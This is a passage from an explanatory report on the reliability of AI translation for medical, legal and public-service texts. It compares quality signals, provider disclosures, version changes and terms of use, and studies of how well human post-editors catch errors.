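| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| A painkiller that causes drowsiness | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

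Back-translation helped doctors far more with the harmful sentences, but relying on it is still risky. In the last row, most doctors in both groups made the wrong decision about a sentence much like the one on the invented Vietnamese sheet.

Even so, quality labels did better than back-translations on the trial's main measure, which weighted each answer by the doctor's confidence. Doctors rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and each step was worth a fifth of a point, added if they were right and subtracted if they were wrong. With quality labels, the average score rose from 11.2% to 19.6% of the maximum. With back-translations, it rose from 7.9% to 8.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

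The two results are consistent because the label group was better at recognising good translations and the back-translation group was better at recognising bad ones. Odd English in a back-translation seems to have made doctors more suspicious, so they also rejected translations that were fine. The main measure weights both mistakes equally. In a hospital where a human translator is available, rejecting a good translation is the safer mistake, because it means calling the translator, while releasing a bad one may injure someone.

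When asked how they would like to receive information about translation quality, the doctors most wanted a simple indication of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories that made medical sense.

The researchers reduced the pressure on the doctors by asking them to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to ignore lawsuits and regulations. Newer systems may also make errors that are harder to see in a back-translation. The finding most likely to last is that a general quality label can look reassuring when a translation is harmful.

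### Four signals and a Spanish-speaking neighbour

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki and colleagues compared four signals directly. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and excluded one who failed the attention checks. Each participant imagined having a Spanish-speaking neighbour and decided whether each of 20 translated sentences about COVID-19 was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it first. They then decided again with the help of one randomly assigned signal. Ten of the translations were safe and ten were not, according to answers five bilingual people had provided beforehand.

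| Signal | Right decisions before | Right decisions after | Good translations accepted | Bad translations called safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 45.4% |
| LLM explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 31.9% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 37.8% |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 31.3% |

The last two columns show decisions participants made with the signal. Without one, they had accepted 73.3% of the good translations and called 49.1% of the bad ones safe, so they did no better than chance on the bad translations, which mattered most.

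Every signal except the highlights produced a statistically significant improvement. The group shown question tables reached the highest accuracy, and Ki and colleagues consider the tables the most effective signal overall. However, that group had also been the most accurate before it saw the tables. Its accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, slightly less than the 11.3 points for back-translation, and the final difference between these two groups was not significant. The tables did clearly better than the highlights and the explanations.

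The highlights came from xCOMET and appeared on the Spanish text. Participants found them the most tiring signal to use, and some complained that they could not understand marks on text in a language they did not know. If xCOMET found no errors, the screen showed a message that AI had not detected any, which could easily reassure people about a bad translation.

LLM explanations helped participants reject bad translations almost as often as the tables did, but made them slightly less likely to accept good ones. In 13.3% of cases, participants changed a correct decision to a wrong one after reading an explanation, the highest rate for any signal. Most of these changes were rejections of good translations. Participants still rated the explanations as helpful as the tables and back-translations, so asking staff which signal they like is a poor way for a hospital to choose one.

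Even with the best signal, people called nearly a third of the bad translations safe. Half of the translations in the trial were bad, far more than most offices would see in Spanish. If people did as well on the council's 1,000 segments, those with question tables would catch about 14 of the 20 critical errors, the same number as the invented tool. They would also send about 149 good segments for review. In practice they might catch fewer errors, because people who see one bad translation in 50 are likely to pay less attention than people who see one in two.

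The bad translations were also artificial. GPT-4o had inserted errors into human translations, and in nine of the ten cases the researchers had designed the error to be critical, such as an altered or missing phrase. AskQE had performed much better on errors of this kind than on natural ones. The same three researchers developed AskQE and ran the trial, so a test by another team would be valuable. Spanish also shares many recognisable words with English, which may have helped participants in a way that Vietnamese would not. Finally, no one's health depended on the decisions. The participants were members of the public who received $5, and another $2 if they got more than 70% of their decisions right.

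### The people who receive the translation

Participants in both trials could read the source. Back-translation is of little use to the family with the discharge sheet because they cannot read the English source or check a back-translation against it.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied how people rely on translations into a language they know. They tested 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington, D.C. Each visitor read four short messages, in Spanish and in English translation, to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. After each message, the visitor chose which of two pictures showed the right place in the museum. The second and third translations contained errors.

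In one message, the character had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which pointed to a decorated floor. The English translation had "write" instead of "stepped on", which made a wall of sticky notes look like the right answer. Visitors with little or no Spanish made significantly more mistakes when a translation was misleading in this way, but those with good Spanish did not. Visitors' confidence did not change significantly with the type of error, so they felt about as sure when the translation had misled them as when it was correct.

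Visitors who knew no Spanish did not rate translations as worse even when the English was obviously odd. One translation called a stringed instrument a "bristle instrument", which should sound strange to any English speaker. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors did not necessarily believe the translations, but went along with them because they could not check them and did not know what else to do.

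Visitors learned after each choice whether it was right. Those who had been misled by errors were slightly less willing to use the tool again (2.90 out of 5) than those who had seen harmless inaccuracies (3.00). A family at home gets no such feedback until something goes wrong. The museum task was also a game with no real consequences, and Xiao and colleagues did not show visitors any of the five signals.

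One way to test whether a translation works is to ask its readers questions about it. *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi et al., 2026) did this with speech translation from English to Portuguese. In the study, 174 speakers recorded short messages about healthcare or everyday matters, such as describing symptoms at a pharmacy, and four open systems translated them. Portuguese speakers answered up to ten questions about each translation, and a bilingual person checked the answers. The original speakers then rated how satisfied they were with the translation, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it.

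Speakers rated the translations before and after they learned how well the recipient had understood. Average ratings fell in every group, by 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 5, so the speakers, who could not read Portuguese, had been a little too optimistic. The recipients' share of correct answers predicted the final ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.56 for a bilingual person's overall quality score and 0.42 to 0.49 for automatic scores, including several COMET models. This may be partly because the speakers had seen the recipients' results before they gave their final ratings. But they had also seen the bilingual person's score, which predicted their ratings less well.

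People gave these answers, and a fully automatic table like AskQE's may not match them. A hospital could still use the idea by having a Vietnamese speaker read a standard sheet and answer questions about its doses and warnings before the ward starts using the sheet.

The pass mark would need to be stricter than the one the speakers in the trial applied. Recipients answered about 91% of the questions correctly for translations that the speakers rated at least 4 out of 5, and Attanasio and colleagues suggest this level as a practical benchmark for deploying a system. At that rate, a family given a discharge sheet with eleven instructions would get about one of them wrong.

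## What providers disclose about their translation systems

A hospital chooses a translation tool before any nurse pastes a discharge sheet into it. If the Vietnamese sheet then harms the patient, an investigator may ask why the hospital chose that tool. To justify the choice, the hospital would need to know:

- which languages and types of text the provider has tested, since a good result for Spanish news is weak evidence about Vietnamese medicine instructions
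- the error rate for each of them, with critical errors counted separately
- what the model learned from
- which version it is using, and whether the provider gives notice before changing it
- what happens to confidential text
- how far it can control terminology, such as the names of drugs and wards.

Google sells Google Cloud Translation and Microsoft sells Azure Translator to organisations for use in their own software and websites. DeepL sells subscriptions to businesses. In January 2026, Google released TranslateGemma, an open model that anyone can download and run. It comes with a model card, a document that describes a model's training, tests, intended uses and known limits.

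The table below draws on Google's *translategemma-27b-it* card, Microsoft's *Azure Translator in Foundry Tools Transparency Note*, DeepL's *Previous Terms & Conditions* and other pages from the same companies. "Not stated" means a search of the provider pages named in this section found no answer. A customer's contract may contain additional or different terms.

| | Google Cloud Translation | DeepL | Azure Translator | TranslateGemma |
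|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages tested | Not stated | 16 language pairs | Not stated (135 on offer) | 55 pairs by software, 10 by people |
| Types of text tested | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | News, fiction and social media in the human test |
| Error rates | Not stated | Not stated, only wins against rivals | Deliberately unpublished | Quality scores for each pair, no rate of critical errors |
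| Training data | Not stated | "Proprietary translation data" | Previously translated documents | Named collections and translations by Gemini |
| Version | A model name without a number | The kind of model only | "Version: 1" | A copy the user can keep |
| Notice of changes | Release notes that rarely mention quality | Months of upgrades, e-mails about software updates | Not stated | The user decides when to switch |
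| Confidential text | Held briefly in memory | Stored temporarily, up to 72 hours after some faults | Not retained | Can stay on the user's own machines |
| Terminology | Glossaries | Glossaries | Custom models | No glossary field in the official template |

### Test results

Only TranslateGemma's documents would let a hospital look up scores for the language it needs. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), by Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues at Google, gives scores for translation from English into 55 languages and regional variants. The scores come from MetricX, an automatic measure on which 0 is best and 25 is worst. In Vietnamese, the largest version of the model scored 1.97 and the smallest 2.87. In Zulu, they scored 6.99 and 18.29. A clinic that chose the smallest version because it runs on a laptop would therefore get slightly worse translations into Vietnamese and very poor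 ones into Zulu.

The team also used a version of MetricX to train the model, which may make the results look better than they are, although a measure not used in training also improved. Professional translators then marked errors under MQM in ten language pairs, and their results do not match the automatic ones well. MetricX scored Chinese (1.86) much better than Swahili (4.45), but the translators deducted more points in Chinese (6.3) than in Swahili (4.2). The texts and reviewers differed, so this doesn't prove that the Swahili was better, but the mismatch is a good reason not to choose a tool by its automatic score.

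The ten pairs did not include Vietnamese. Google also trained the model on Somali, Armenian and Haitian Creole, but Finkelstein and colleagues report no scores for them. The model card describes safety tests for child abuse material, violence, hate speech and stereotypes, but mentions no medical or legal tests. These safety tests would not detect a translation error such as a missing "not" in a discharge sheet.

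Meta warns that its open model, NLLB, is a research model and is not intended for medical or legal texts or for whole documents. It also warns that NLLB's output cannot serve as a certified translation. Researchers have adapted the model for legal texts in Mizo.

Detailed figures also let outsiders find mistakes. TranslateGemma's model card lists a COMET score of 81.6 for the smallest version, while the technical report lists 80.1. The report lists 81.6 for a different model, so somebody may have copied the wrong line. Nobody outside Google could catch a similar mistake in the test results for its commercial service.

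Microsoft measures Azure Translator continuously but does not publish the scores. Its transparency note is the most informative of the commercial documents about what can go wrong. The note lists inverted negations, changed numbers, omissions and invented content as "high-severity errors". Microsoft describes these errors as rare but gives no rate and does not distinguish among the 135 languages, so the claim is of little use to a hospital with Somali patients. Serious errors were common in the Seattle hospital's test of Azure in Vietnamese and Somali, although the graders' category was broader than Microsoft's and the engine may have changed since.

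The note also explains that the service, like most others, translates sentence by sentence and usually ignores the sentences on either side. Pasting in the ear clinic's whole letter about "your hearing" would therefore help only if the system uses the surrounding sentences. To translate between some languages, such as Swahili and Hindi, the software first translates into a third, such as English, which adds a second chance of error. However, Microsoft's product page, *Azure-Translator-Text-translation*, says the service uses NMT "and/or" LLMs, so a customer cannot be sure that the note describes the model that will translate the letter.

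### Training data, confidentiality and terminology

DeepL describes its training material as "years of proprietary translation data", and Microsoft refers to previously translated documents. A council could not tell from either description whether a system was trained on legal Spanish from Spain or Mexico.

TranslateGemma's developers trained it partly on web text translated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model. Gemini produced 128 versions of each passage, and the developers used software to score them and keep the best. For many smaller languages, they used human translations instead. TranslateGemma may have picked up Gemini's tendencies, so Gemini would be a poor choice for a hospital that wants to check TranslateGemma's output.

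Providers are clearest about confidentiality. Google Cloud holds text briefly in memory and does not use it to train its translation features. DeepL stores business customers' text only as long as the service requires, but may keep it in encrypted form for up to 72 hours when certain faults occur. Microsoft also publishes outside attestations of its data security, including a "High" rating under FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud services. These attestations do not assess translation accuracy.

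Such promises may not cover text that a nurse enters into a free translation tool. DeepL's business terms define confidential information to exclude anything a customer enters into its free website. Most of the AI translation users in Vieira's UK survey had used openly available tools.

Google and DeepL accept terminology glossaries, and Microsoft lets customers train custom models on their own past translations. In its note, Microsoft describes the output of these models as typically much better. In the Seattle hospital's trial, custom training helped only in Vietnamese.

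### Why the version matters

If a provider replaces a translation model after a hospital has tested it, the test results may no longer apply, and the hospital may not know that the model has changed.

Google Cloud's *Translation LLM (TLLM) model* gives the name of Google's specialised translation LLM as "general/translation-llm", with no version number. The software returns this name with every translation, so a hospital that logged it would have identical entries before and after an upgrade. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation release notes* list one general improvement in this model's quality, in May 2025, in a single sentence that gives no languages or figures. The last quality update they list for the older NMT model was in October 2017. However, Google Cloud's *Translate text* advertises "ongoing quality advancements" in that model, so Google has probably made changes that it did not list.

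The public Google Translate service changed more visibly. Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost* reports that Google announced a move to its latest Gemini models on 12 December 2025. The change took effect the same day, so users had no time to test the new system first. Vieira's test of the Mental Health Act passage dates from a year earlier and may describe a system that no longer exists.

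DeepL lists upgrades to its main model in April 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, with another planned for June 2026. The gaps are seven, four and three months, so a hospital that tested DeepL once a year would spend much of the year using a model it had not tested. According to DeepL's *Understanding model types*, the company may switch models when it sees a net benefit, which can include a large gain in speed with "at most a very slight quality trade-off". DeepL presents this as convenient because customers never have to keep track of model names, which is probably true for a shopping website.

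An update can also improve a system overall but make it worse in a particular language pair. Human reviewers preferred TranslateGemma, an improved version of Gemma 3, in most language pairs. From Japanese into English, however, its error penalty rose from 11.6 points to 13.4 because it mistranslated more names. An asylum office would want to know about such a decline before accepting an upgrade, but would not learn of it from a note that quality "has been improved".

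A hospital can watch for unannounced changes by translating the same set of sentences every month and comparing the results. If an update alters the translation of one sentence in ten, and the changes are independent, a set of 30 sentences will show at least one change with probability

`1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%`

A change in wording may be harmless, and some LLMs vary their output even without an update. But when the wording changes, the hospital knows to have a bilingual person check the translation again.

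Some institutions buy AI translation through an intermediary, which adds another party that can change the model. In July, Phrase told customers in its *Weekly Release Notes* (2026) that the Google engine in its product now used "Google's latest translation model". Google's release notes had no entry after February. Phrase may have switched to a model that Google already offered, but customers could not tell this from either set of notes.

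The model version also matters when someone disputes a translation. In the Kentucky search case, the driver's lawyers could not show what the trooper's app had displayed. If someone enters the same sentence later, a different model may translate it. DeepL's *Changelog* describes an identifier that locates a request in the company's logs, but under DeepL's terms those logs contain no text. Deleting the text protects a patient's privacy, but it also leaves the hospital's own copy as the only evidence of the translation.

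A hospital can keep its own copy of TranslateGemma. The sample code on the model card turns off random token selection, so the same text on the same set-up should nearly always produce the same translation. Whoever runs the model must also maintain and secure the system, which a small clinic may not be able to do.

### Marketing claims and terms of use

DeepL advertises that it won 94% of "head-to-head language-pair comparisons" in blind tests by language experts in March 2026. The tests covered 16 language pairs and five rivals: Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. If DeepL faced every rival in every pair, it won 75 of 80 comparisons, with an average of 600 of the 48,000 individual tests in each. DeepL could win a comparison by 310 preferences to 290, so the 94% figure does not mean that experts preferred 94% of its translations. It also does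 not show how many of them contained a critical error. DeepL disclosed less in 2024, when it declined to explain its testing beyond a press release, according to The Decoder's *DeepL launches new AI model for translation and text editing*.

Under its terms, DeepL is "neither obligated to ensure nor warrants correctness or accuracy" of the output. It commits to reasonable efforts to keep the service running 97% of the time, or 99% for customers on its Business plan. A hospital using DeepL therefore has a target for availability but none for translation errors, such as an omitted "not".

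The terms leave most of the remaining risk with the customer:

- The customer alone must decide whether its use counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, for which DeepL does not intend its services.
- With Translation Flows, a feature that automates translation, the customer must review everything before publication and may not rely on DeepL's quality scores alone.
- A customer that builds DeepL into its own application must tell users when they are reading unedited DeepL output, but must not suggest that DeepL is responsible for it.
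- If the customer is at fault in breaking the terms and a third party makes a claim against DeepL as a result, the customer must cover the cost.

Microsoft's advertising and guidance are hard to reconcile. The product page, *Azure AI Translator*, promotes custom models as a way to improve accuracy in "specialized industries such as legal, medical, or technical fields". In its transparency note, Microsoft lists legal documents as an unsupported use and says that translating medical records should include human oversight. Microsoft also did not design or evaluate the service for awarding or denying benefits. Its examples are medical insurance and loans, but a council that uses machine-translated answers to decide claims for help with rent is doing something very similar. A buyer who saw only the product page could easily choose the tool for a purpose that Microsoft advises against.

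Google says its translation LLM offers the "highest available quality" and gets better automatic scores, but it does not give the scores. Under Google Cloud's *Attribution Requirements*, customers who show unedited translations to the public must publish a notice that Google "disclaims all warranties related to the translations", including any warranty of accuracy.

Google also suggests optional wording for translated websites, which says that the original is the official text and that any discrepancies in the translation are "not binding". If the council in the earlier example used this wording on its online form, the risk of translation errors would pass from Google to the council and then to the applicant, who answered a question about a *fideicomiso* because she could not read the official version. Whether such disclaimers are legally enforceable is a separate question.

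Phone makers are blunter. Apple warns in its terms, which Vieira quotes, that its translation app "should not be relied on in circumstances where you could be harmed", and specifically mentions high-risk situations and the diagnosis or treatment of any medical condition. Samsung advertised its live phone call translation with the example of a traveller ordering a taxi, and its terms do not guarantee accuracy. More than half of the AI translation users in Vieira's survey had used a personal device at work. In such cases the worker had probably accepted the terms, and the employer may never have seen them.

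### What providers owe their users

Providers have a reasonable case for refusing to guarantee accuracy. All translation models make errors, as did the professional translators in the Seattle test. Uses also vary too much for one certificate to cover them all. Microsoft makes a similar argument about test scores. It says that quality depends on the texts tested, that there is no standard set of test texts, and that customers tolerate different levels of error, so it advises them to test the service on their own material.

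Vieira accepts that a guarantee may be impossible, but argues that companies can be transparent, even if transparency often conflicts with their financial interests. This seems right. If test results depend on the texts used, a provider can name those texts, as Google did when it tested TranslateGemma on texts from WMT. Niklaus and colleagues showed that specialist tests are also possible, using Swiss laws and headnotes.

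A better objection is that having specialists check medical, legal and official texts in 135 languages would be expensive, and a provider cannot foresee every use. But a provider could at least state, for each language, whether people have evaluated the output and on what kind of text. Aytas (2026), who analysed nine corporate documents from 2018 to 2024, proposes that providers publish summaries of their training data, the limits of their systems in particular fields, and known types of error. One person selected and interpreted the documents, so the analysis is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The proposal is still realistic, since Microsoft already publishes much of the information on limits and errors.

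Leaving the testing to customers works for a children's hospital with its own language staff, but it is much less realistic for the charities in the West Midlands survey, most of which had no translation policy. Customer testing also means that many institutions pay for nearly the same test. DeepL's terms forbid "benchmark or other capacity testing" of its technical infrastructure without written permission. The clause seems aimed at preventing server overload, but a hospital planning a large quality test would be wise to ask first.

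Publishing version numbers and giving advance notice of model changes would cost providers far less than new tests. Commercial secrecy may be why a company won't list its training data, but it is hardly a reason to keep customers from finding out when the model has changed. Keeping the old version available for a few months would also give a hospital time to test the new one before its patients depend on it.

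## What human review involves and what it misses

Providers leave most of the checking to their customers, and automatic signals miss many serious errors, so the main safeguard left for the Vietnamese discharge sheet is a person who reads both languages. That person can also overlook the missing "not", and researchers have measured how often reviewers miss errors of this kind.

### From comparison to sign-off

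A thorough review has four steps.

1. The reviewer compares each Vietnamese sentence with the English and looks for anything missing, added or changed.
2. The reviewer corrects the errors.
3. A second person compares the corrected translation with the English again, a step that translators call revision.
4. Someone with the authority to release the sheet signs it off.

Comparing the translation with the source is the most important part of the review, because the Vietnamese alone gives little sign that a "not" is missing. The person who signs may be a ward manager who reads no Vietnamese, so how far the signature can be trusted depends on the evidence that somebody compared the texts.

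Light post-editing corrects the meaning and makes the text understandable, but leaves clumsy wording alone. Full post-editing aims for a text as good as a human translation. Either should restore the "not", but only full post-editing would fix awkward word order or an inconsistent name for the ward. Clients have gradually come to accept less. Biel describes how "good enough" quality at first meant full post-editing, then included light post-editing, and now sometimes means raw AI output, even for high-stakes texts.

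The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published three standards that apply to this work.

| Standard | What it covers | What it requires of the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 18587 (2017) | Full post-editing of AI translations | The post-editor needs a translation degree, another degree plus two years of full-time experience, or five years of full-time experience |
| ISO 17100 (2015) | Human translation services | The translator checks the work, then a second qualified person compares all of it with the source |
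| ISO 20771 (2020) | Legal translation | The translator needs formal qualifications, substantial experience of legal translation and continuing training |

Biel points out that ISO 20771 is much stricter about qualifications than ISO 17100. All three standards are voluntary unless a contract, a certification scheme or a law refers to them. ISO 17100 does not cover post-edited AI translation, so a firm certified under it can sell post-edited texts that no second person has revised. A hospital that wants a second reader should require one in its contract.

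### Orange County's court translations

The Superior Court in Orange County, California, has its own AI translation system, and certified translators check the output. *AI in court translation* (Runyon, 2025) describes the system, based on a webinar with the court's deputy chief operations officer, Blanca Escobedo. The court customised Microsoft's Azure translation engine with its own terminology and started with Spanish and Vietnamese. The system runs on the court's premises behind a firewall, and reviewers sign confidentiality agreements.

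The court began with educational materials and video scripts, where a mistake would do relatively little damage. Later phases include juvenile reports, which are typically more than 100 pages long. Certified translators review and score each output. According to *Navigating AI in court translation*, a guide from the National Center for State Courts, the court also tracks errors to improve the system and adds disclaimers to translated documents.

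| Language | Usable without changes | Needed minor corrections | Contained major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Vietnamese | 57% | 39% | 4% |

Runyon attributes the difference between the languages to the larger amount of Spanish training material. The languages differ mostly in minor errors, and the shares of translations with major errors are almost equal. A reviewer of Vietnamese therefore has to correct about ten translations with minor errors for every one with a major error, compared with about six in Spanish. This takes time and attention that the reviewer could spend finding major errors.

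The results look much better than those from the Seattle hospital, which also used a customised Azure engine for Vietnamese, but the texts and the definitions of a serious error were different. The court's figures also don't include the length of the translations, so they are hard to apply to the juvenile reports. If 3% of one-page leaflets contain a major error, a 100-page report of similar difficulty would have major errors on about three pages. A judge may use such a report to decide where a child will live, so the court would be unwise to trust translated reports as much as it trusts translated leaflets.

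Escobedo reported lower spending on translation and much faster turnaround, so checking every output did not cancel out the savings. But the percentages describe the engine's output before anyone corrected it. They cover only the errors that the certified translators found, not any they missed.

### How much time post-editing saves

The best workplace evidence on speed comes from *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Implementation Impacts in Social and Health Care*. From March to June 2024, Martikainen, Smolander and colleagues followed the four in-house translators of a Finnish public authority that runs health and social services. The translators, who worked mainly from Finnish into Swedish, translated about half of each text from scratch and post-edited GPT-4's version of the other half, inside their usual translation software.

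Over 908 segments, the team averaged 2.40 characters per second when translating from scratch and 2.75 when post-editing, an increase of about 14%. One translator, who produced 61% of the segments, was 2% slower with GPT-4, while the other three were 18%, 28% and 102% faster. Giving each translator equal weight raises the average gain to 37%, but four translators are too few for either average to reliably predict the gain at another office.

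The translators accepted 11% of the Swedish segments and 16% of the English ones without changes, and edited roughly half the words. Translators also change wording to suit their own style, so the edited words were not necessarily all wrong. GPT-4 received one segment at a time, without the rest of the document or a list of the authority's terms. Its translations would probably have needed fewer edits if it had been given both.

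Martikainen and colleagues also excluded segments with a negative recorded time, which mostly occurred when a translator went back to a segment later. Going back is part of careful checking, so the figures may understate how long a thorough review takes. The study measured speed and edits, but not the errors that remained. The comparison of vital documents in the United States assessed the finished texts and found similar overall quality from post-editing and translation from scratch.

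At the Finnish team's speeds, a discharge sheet of 243 words, the median length in Seattle, would take about ten minutes to translate and nine to post-edit. A 100-page report at 1,500 characters per page would take about 17 hours to translate and 15 to post-edit. The AI draft saves only about a minute on the sheet, but the work is short either way. If a family has to wait three days, almost all of the delay comes from finding a translator and waiting in a queue.

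### Errors that professional reviewers miss

Researchers can find out what reviewers overlook by planting errors in a translation and checking which ones remain after review. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 professional translators, half working into Italian and half into Dutch. The translators post-edited Meta's NLLB translations of 64 English documents, which were biomedical abstracts and social media posts. The researchers had inserted 13 critical errors into the translations by hand, including a removed negation, swapped numbers and wrong acronyms.

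Six translators worked without highlights marking possible errors. Together they had 78 chances to correct a planted error and did so 34 times (44%). The other 18 translators saw highlights and corrected 60% to 63%, depending on where the highlights came from.

Without highlights, the translators corrected a wrong acronym only once in 24 chances, but they corrected 33 of 54 other errors (61%). Most may not have known the acronyms, since the researchers chose texts that translators could handle without specialist knowledge. A reviewer on a cardiology ward should do better with the ward's own abbreviations.

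The removed negation is the closest match to the discharge sheet. Three of the six translators who worked without highlights restored it. Only five of the other 12 did, although automatic tools had highlighted the error for them in both languages. This is one error in one document, so the exact numbers mean little, but they suggest that a reader may still get the wrong instruction after a tool has detected a missing "not" and a professional has checked the text.

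Six more translators per language then checked a sample of 148 segments for errors of every kind. Their assessments showed that unaided editing had worked much better in Italian than in Dutch.

| Major errors in the sample | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 55 | 39 |
| After editing without highlights | 19 | 24 |
| After editing with highlights from xCOMET | 28 | 30 |
| After editing with highlights based on NLLB's own uncertainty | 42 | 18 |

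Each figure for edited text averages only three translators, so individual differences could explain much of the variation. Still, three of the four groups with automatic highlights left more major errors than the group without them. A hospital that buys highlighting software because it catches planted errors might therefore see no overall improvement. Some translators called the highlights a distraction, and some decided to ignore them and check every sentence.

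NLLB is an older model, and newer systems would make fewer errors of their own. This matters less for the 13 planted errors, which would be just as wrong in a better system's output and might be harder to notice if the text around them were correct.

Subject knowledge helps reviewers correct translations. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, had two groups correct French translations of English abstracts about language technology. One group was 16 researchers in the field, who were encouraged to edit their own abstracts. The other was a mixed group of four translators, linguists, students and teachers of translation. The comparison covers 24 texts that both groups edited.

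| What happened to the errors | Researchers | Translation group |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Changed, but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left untouched | 68 | 131 |
| New errors introduced | 33 | 26 |

The researchers corrected 72% of the machine's errors, and the translation group corrected 54%. The AI translations had an average quality score of 62 out of 100, which rose to 87 after the researchers' edits and to 78 after the translation group's. All the critical errors in the edited texts came from one text edited by a member of the translation group, which shows how much the result depends on the reviewer.

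The researchers had an unusual advantage because they were working with their own papers and probably knew what they had meant. But they made relatively more errors that changed or omitted content, while the translation group made more errors of language and terminology. For a discharge sheet, this supports pairing a qualified translator with a Vietnamese-speaking nurse or pharmacist, if the hospital has one.

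In both groups, people introduced about one new error for every seven or eight they corrected. Reviewers who change wording only because they prefer another version risk adding errors without correcting any.

### Automation bias and time pressure

Fluent translations have been making the reviewer's job harder for years. Yamada, at Kansai University in Japan, repeated a 2014 experiment in which college students had post-edited output from an older version of Google Translate that used statistics about phrases. With the newer neural version, the finished texts contained fewer errors overall, but the students corrected a smaller share of the errors they were given.

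One explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Biel describes an "illusion of quality", in which natural wording makes people less likely to look for errors in meaning. People who sensibly leave routine work to the machine can, with repetition, come to accept whatever it produces.

But a missed error does not prove automation bias, because the translator may not have known the right acronym. A clearer test records what people think before they see the machine's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports such a test with medical experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and then received AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to change their minds 67 times about whether the share was above 25%. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, or about 7% of all assessments, replaced a correct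 judgement with a wrong one.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The numbers were too small for a firm statistical conclusion, and judging images is different from comparing texts. Post-editors may be more exposed to the bias than these experts were, because they see the AI translation from the start and have no earlier judgement to return to. A hospital could reduce the problem by having the reviewer translate the doses and warnings, only a few sentences on most sheets, before looking at the AI version.

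Fast work is not necessarily careless. Sarti and colleagues found no clear link between a translator's speed and the improvement in quality. But the fast translators in their study chose their own pace, so the finding may not apply to someone who has 20 sheets to approve before the end of a shift.

### Lawyers who review their own translations

Many lawyers who use AI translation do little or no review of the output. Biel summarises surveys from Poland, Greece and Canada, all published since 2024. In Poland, legal practitioners had high trust in general-purpose translation tools and showed little awareness of the risks. In Greece and Canada, lawyers regularly used free tools and were very satisfied with them, but a substantial proportion did little or no post-editing.

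As with the UK public service workers in Vieira's survey, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the translations were good.

Professional translators use the same kind of software differently. In a 2023 survey of 474 people at 24 institutions, also summarised by Biel, about 80% used neural machine translation for legal texts. They generally treated its output as suggestions and relied mainly on databases of previously approved translations. A rule that bans or permits "the use of AI translation" does not distinguish between these uses. An office would do better to specify who must compare the texts and what that person must be able to read.

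Lawyers could be good reviewers if they know both languages well. They are more likely than a general translator to notice that *fideicomiso* suggests a bank to a Mexican reader, just as the researchers found errors in their own field that the translation group missed. In the surveys, however, many lawyers were not reviewing the translations at all.

### Finding errors and justifying choices

One reason for keeping a person involved is that people find errors. The other is that somebody must be able to justify the translation to a patient, a tribunal or anyone else entitled to ask about it. Improvements in software affect these two reasons differently.

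The value of a reviewer who looks for errors depends on how many there are to find. The number of errors after review is

`errors after review = e × (1 − c) + n`

Here `e` is the number of errors before review, `c` is the share the reviewer corrects and `n` is the number of new errors the reviewer introduces. For example, a reviewer of 1,000 discharge sheets might correct half the critical errors and introduce one. These figures are invented, though the unaided professionals did correct about half of the planted errors.

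- If the AI makes 20 critical errors, 20 × 0.5 + 1 = 11 remain, so review prevents nine.
- If it makes two, 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2 remain, so review changes nothing.
- If it makes one, 1 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 remain on average, so review does slight harm.

A careful reviewer who changes little would introduce fewer errors, which would lower the break-even point. But as AI translation improves, routine review prevents less harm, and the hospital might eventually prevent more by giving its translators other work. Translation of Spanish discharge sheets may be close to that point. The Seattle results for Somali were far from it, although newer models may be closer.

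Better software does much less to reduce the need for justification. Suppose the council with the rent assistance form has a system that makes fewer errors than professional translators on every kind of text the council issues. The system still translates "trust" as *fideicomiso*, and the applicant from Mexico asks a tribunal why the form used that word.

She wants to know why the council chose a word that would mislead Mexican applicants. The council could truthfully reply that its system makes fewer errors than human translators do, but that would not explain the choice. *Fideicomiso* was one of several defensible translations, so it might not even count as an error in the tests behind the council's claim.

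One good objection to this argument is that the council can justify using the system in general, and that this is enough for most sentences. Nobody needs a reason for translating "500 mg" as "500 mg" beyond the fact that it is correct. A sentence needs its own justification only where there is a real choice that affects the reader, and most sentences in a letter about parking or opening hours involve no such choice.

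Human reviewers, like translation software, often can't explain why a particular word was used. If a translator approves 30 forms in a morning and never notices the word, the signature identifies somebody to question, but that person can't explain the choice any better than the software can. Biel notes that many legal systems require certified human translations so that a named professional takes responsibility. But a council could accept liability and pay compensation without being able to explain its choice of words.

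The need for justification therefore remains a reason to have a person decide the points where several translations are defensible and the choice could affect somebody's rights, but not a reason to have a person check every line. The council's lawyer and a translator could decide once how to translate "trust", before the form goes out, and record their reasons. An LLM could list the possible translations and their drawbacks in advance, as long as people make the decision.

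### When the alternative is no translation

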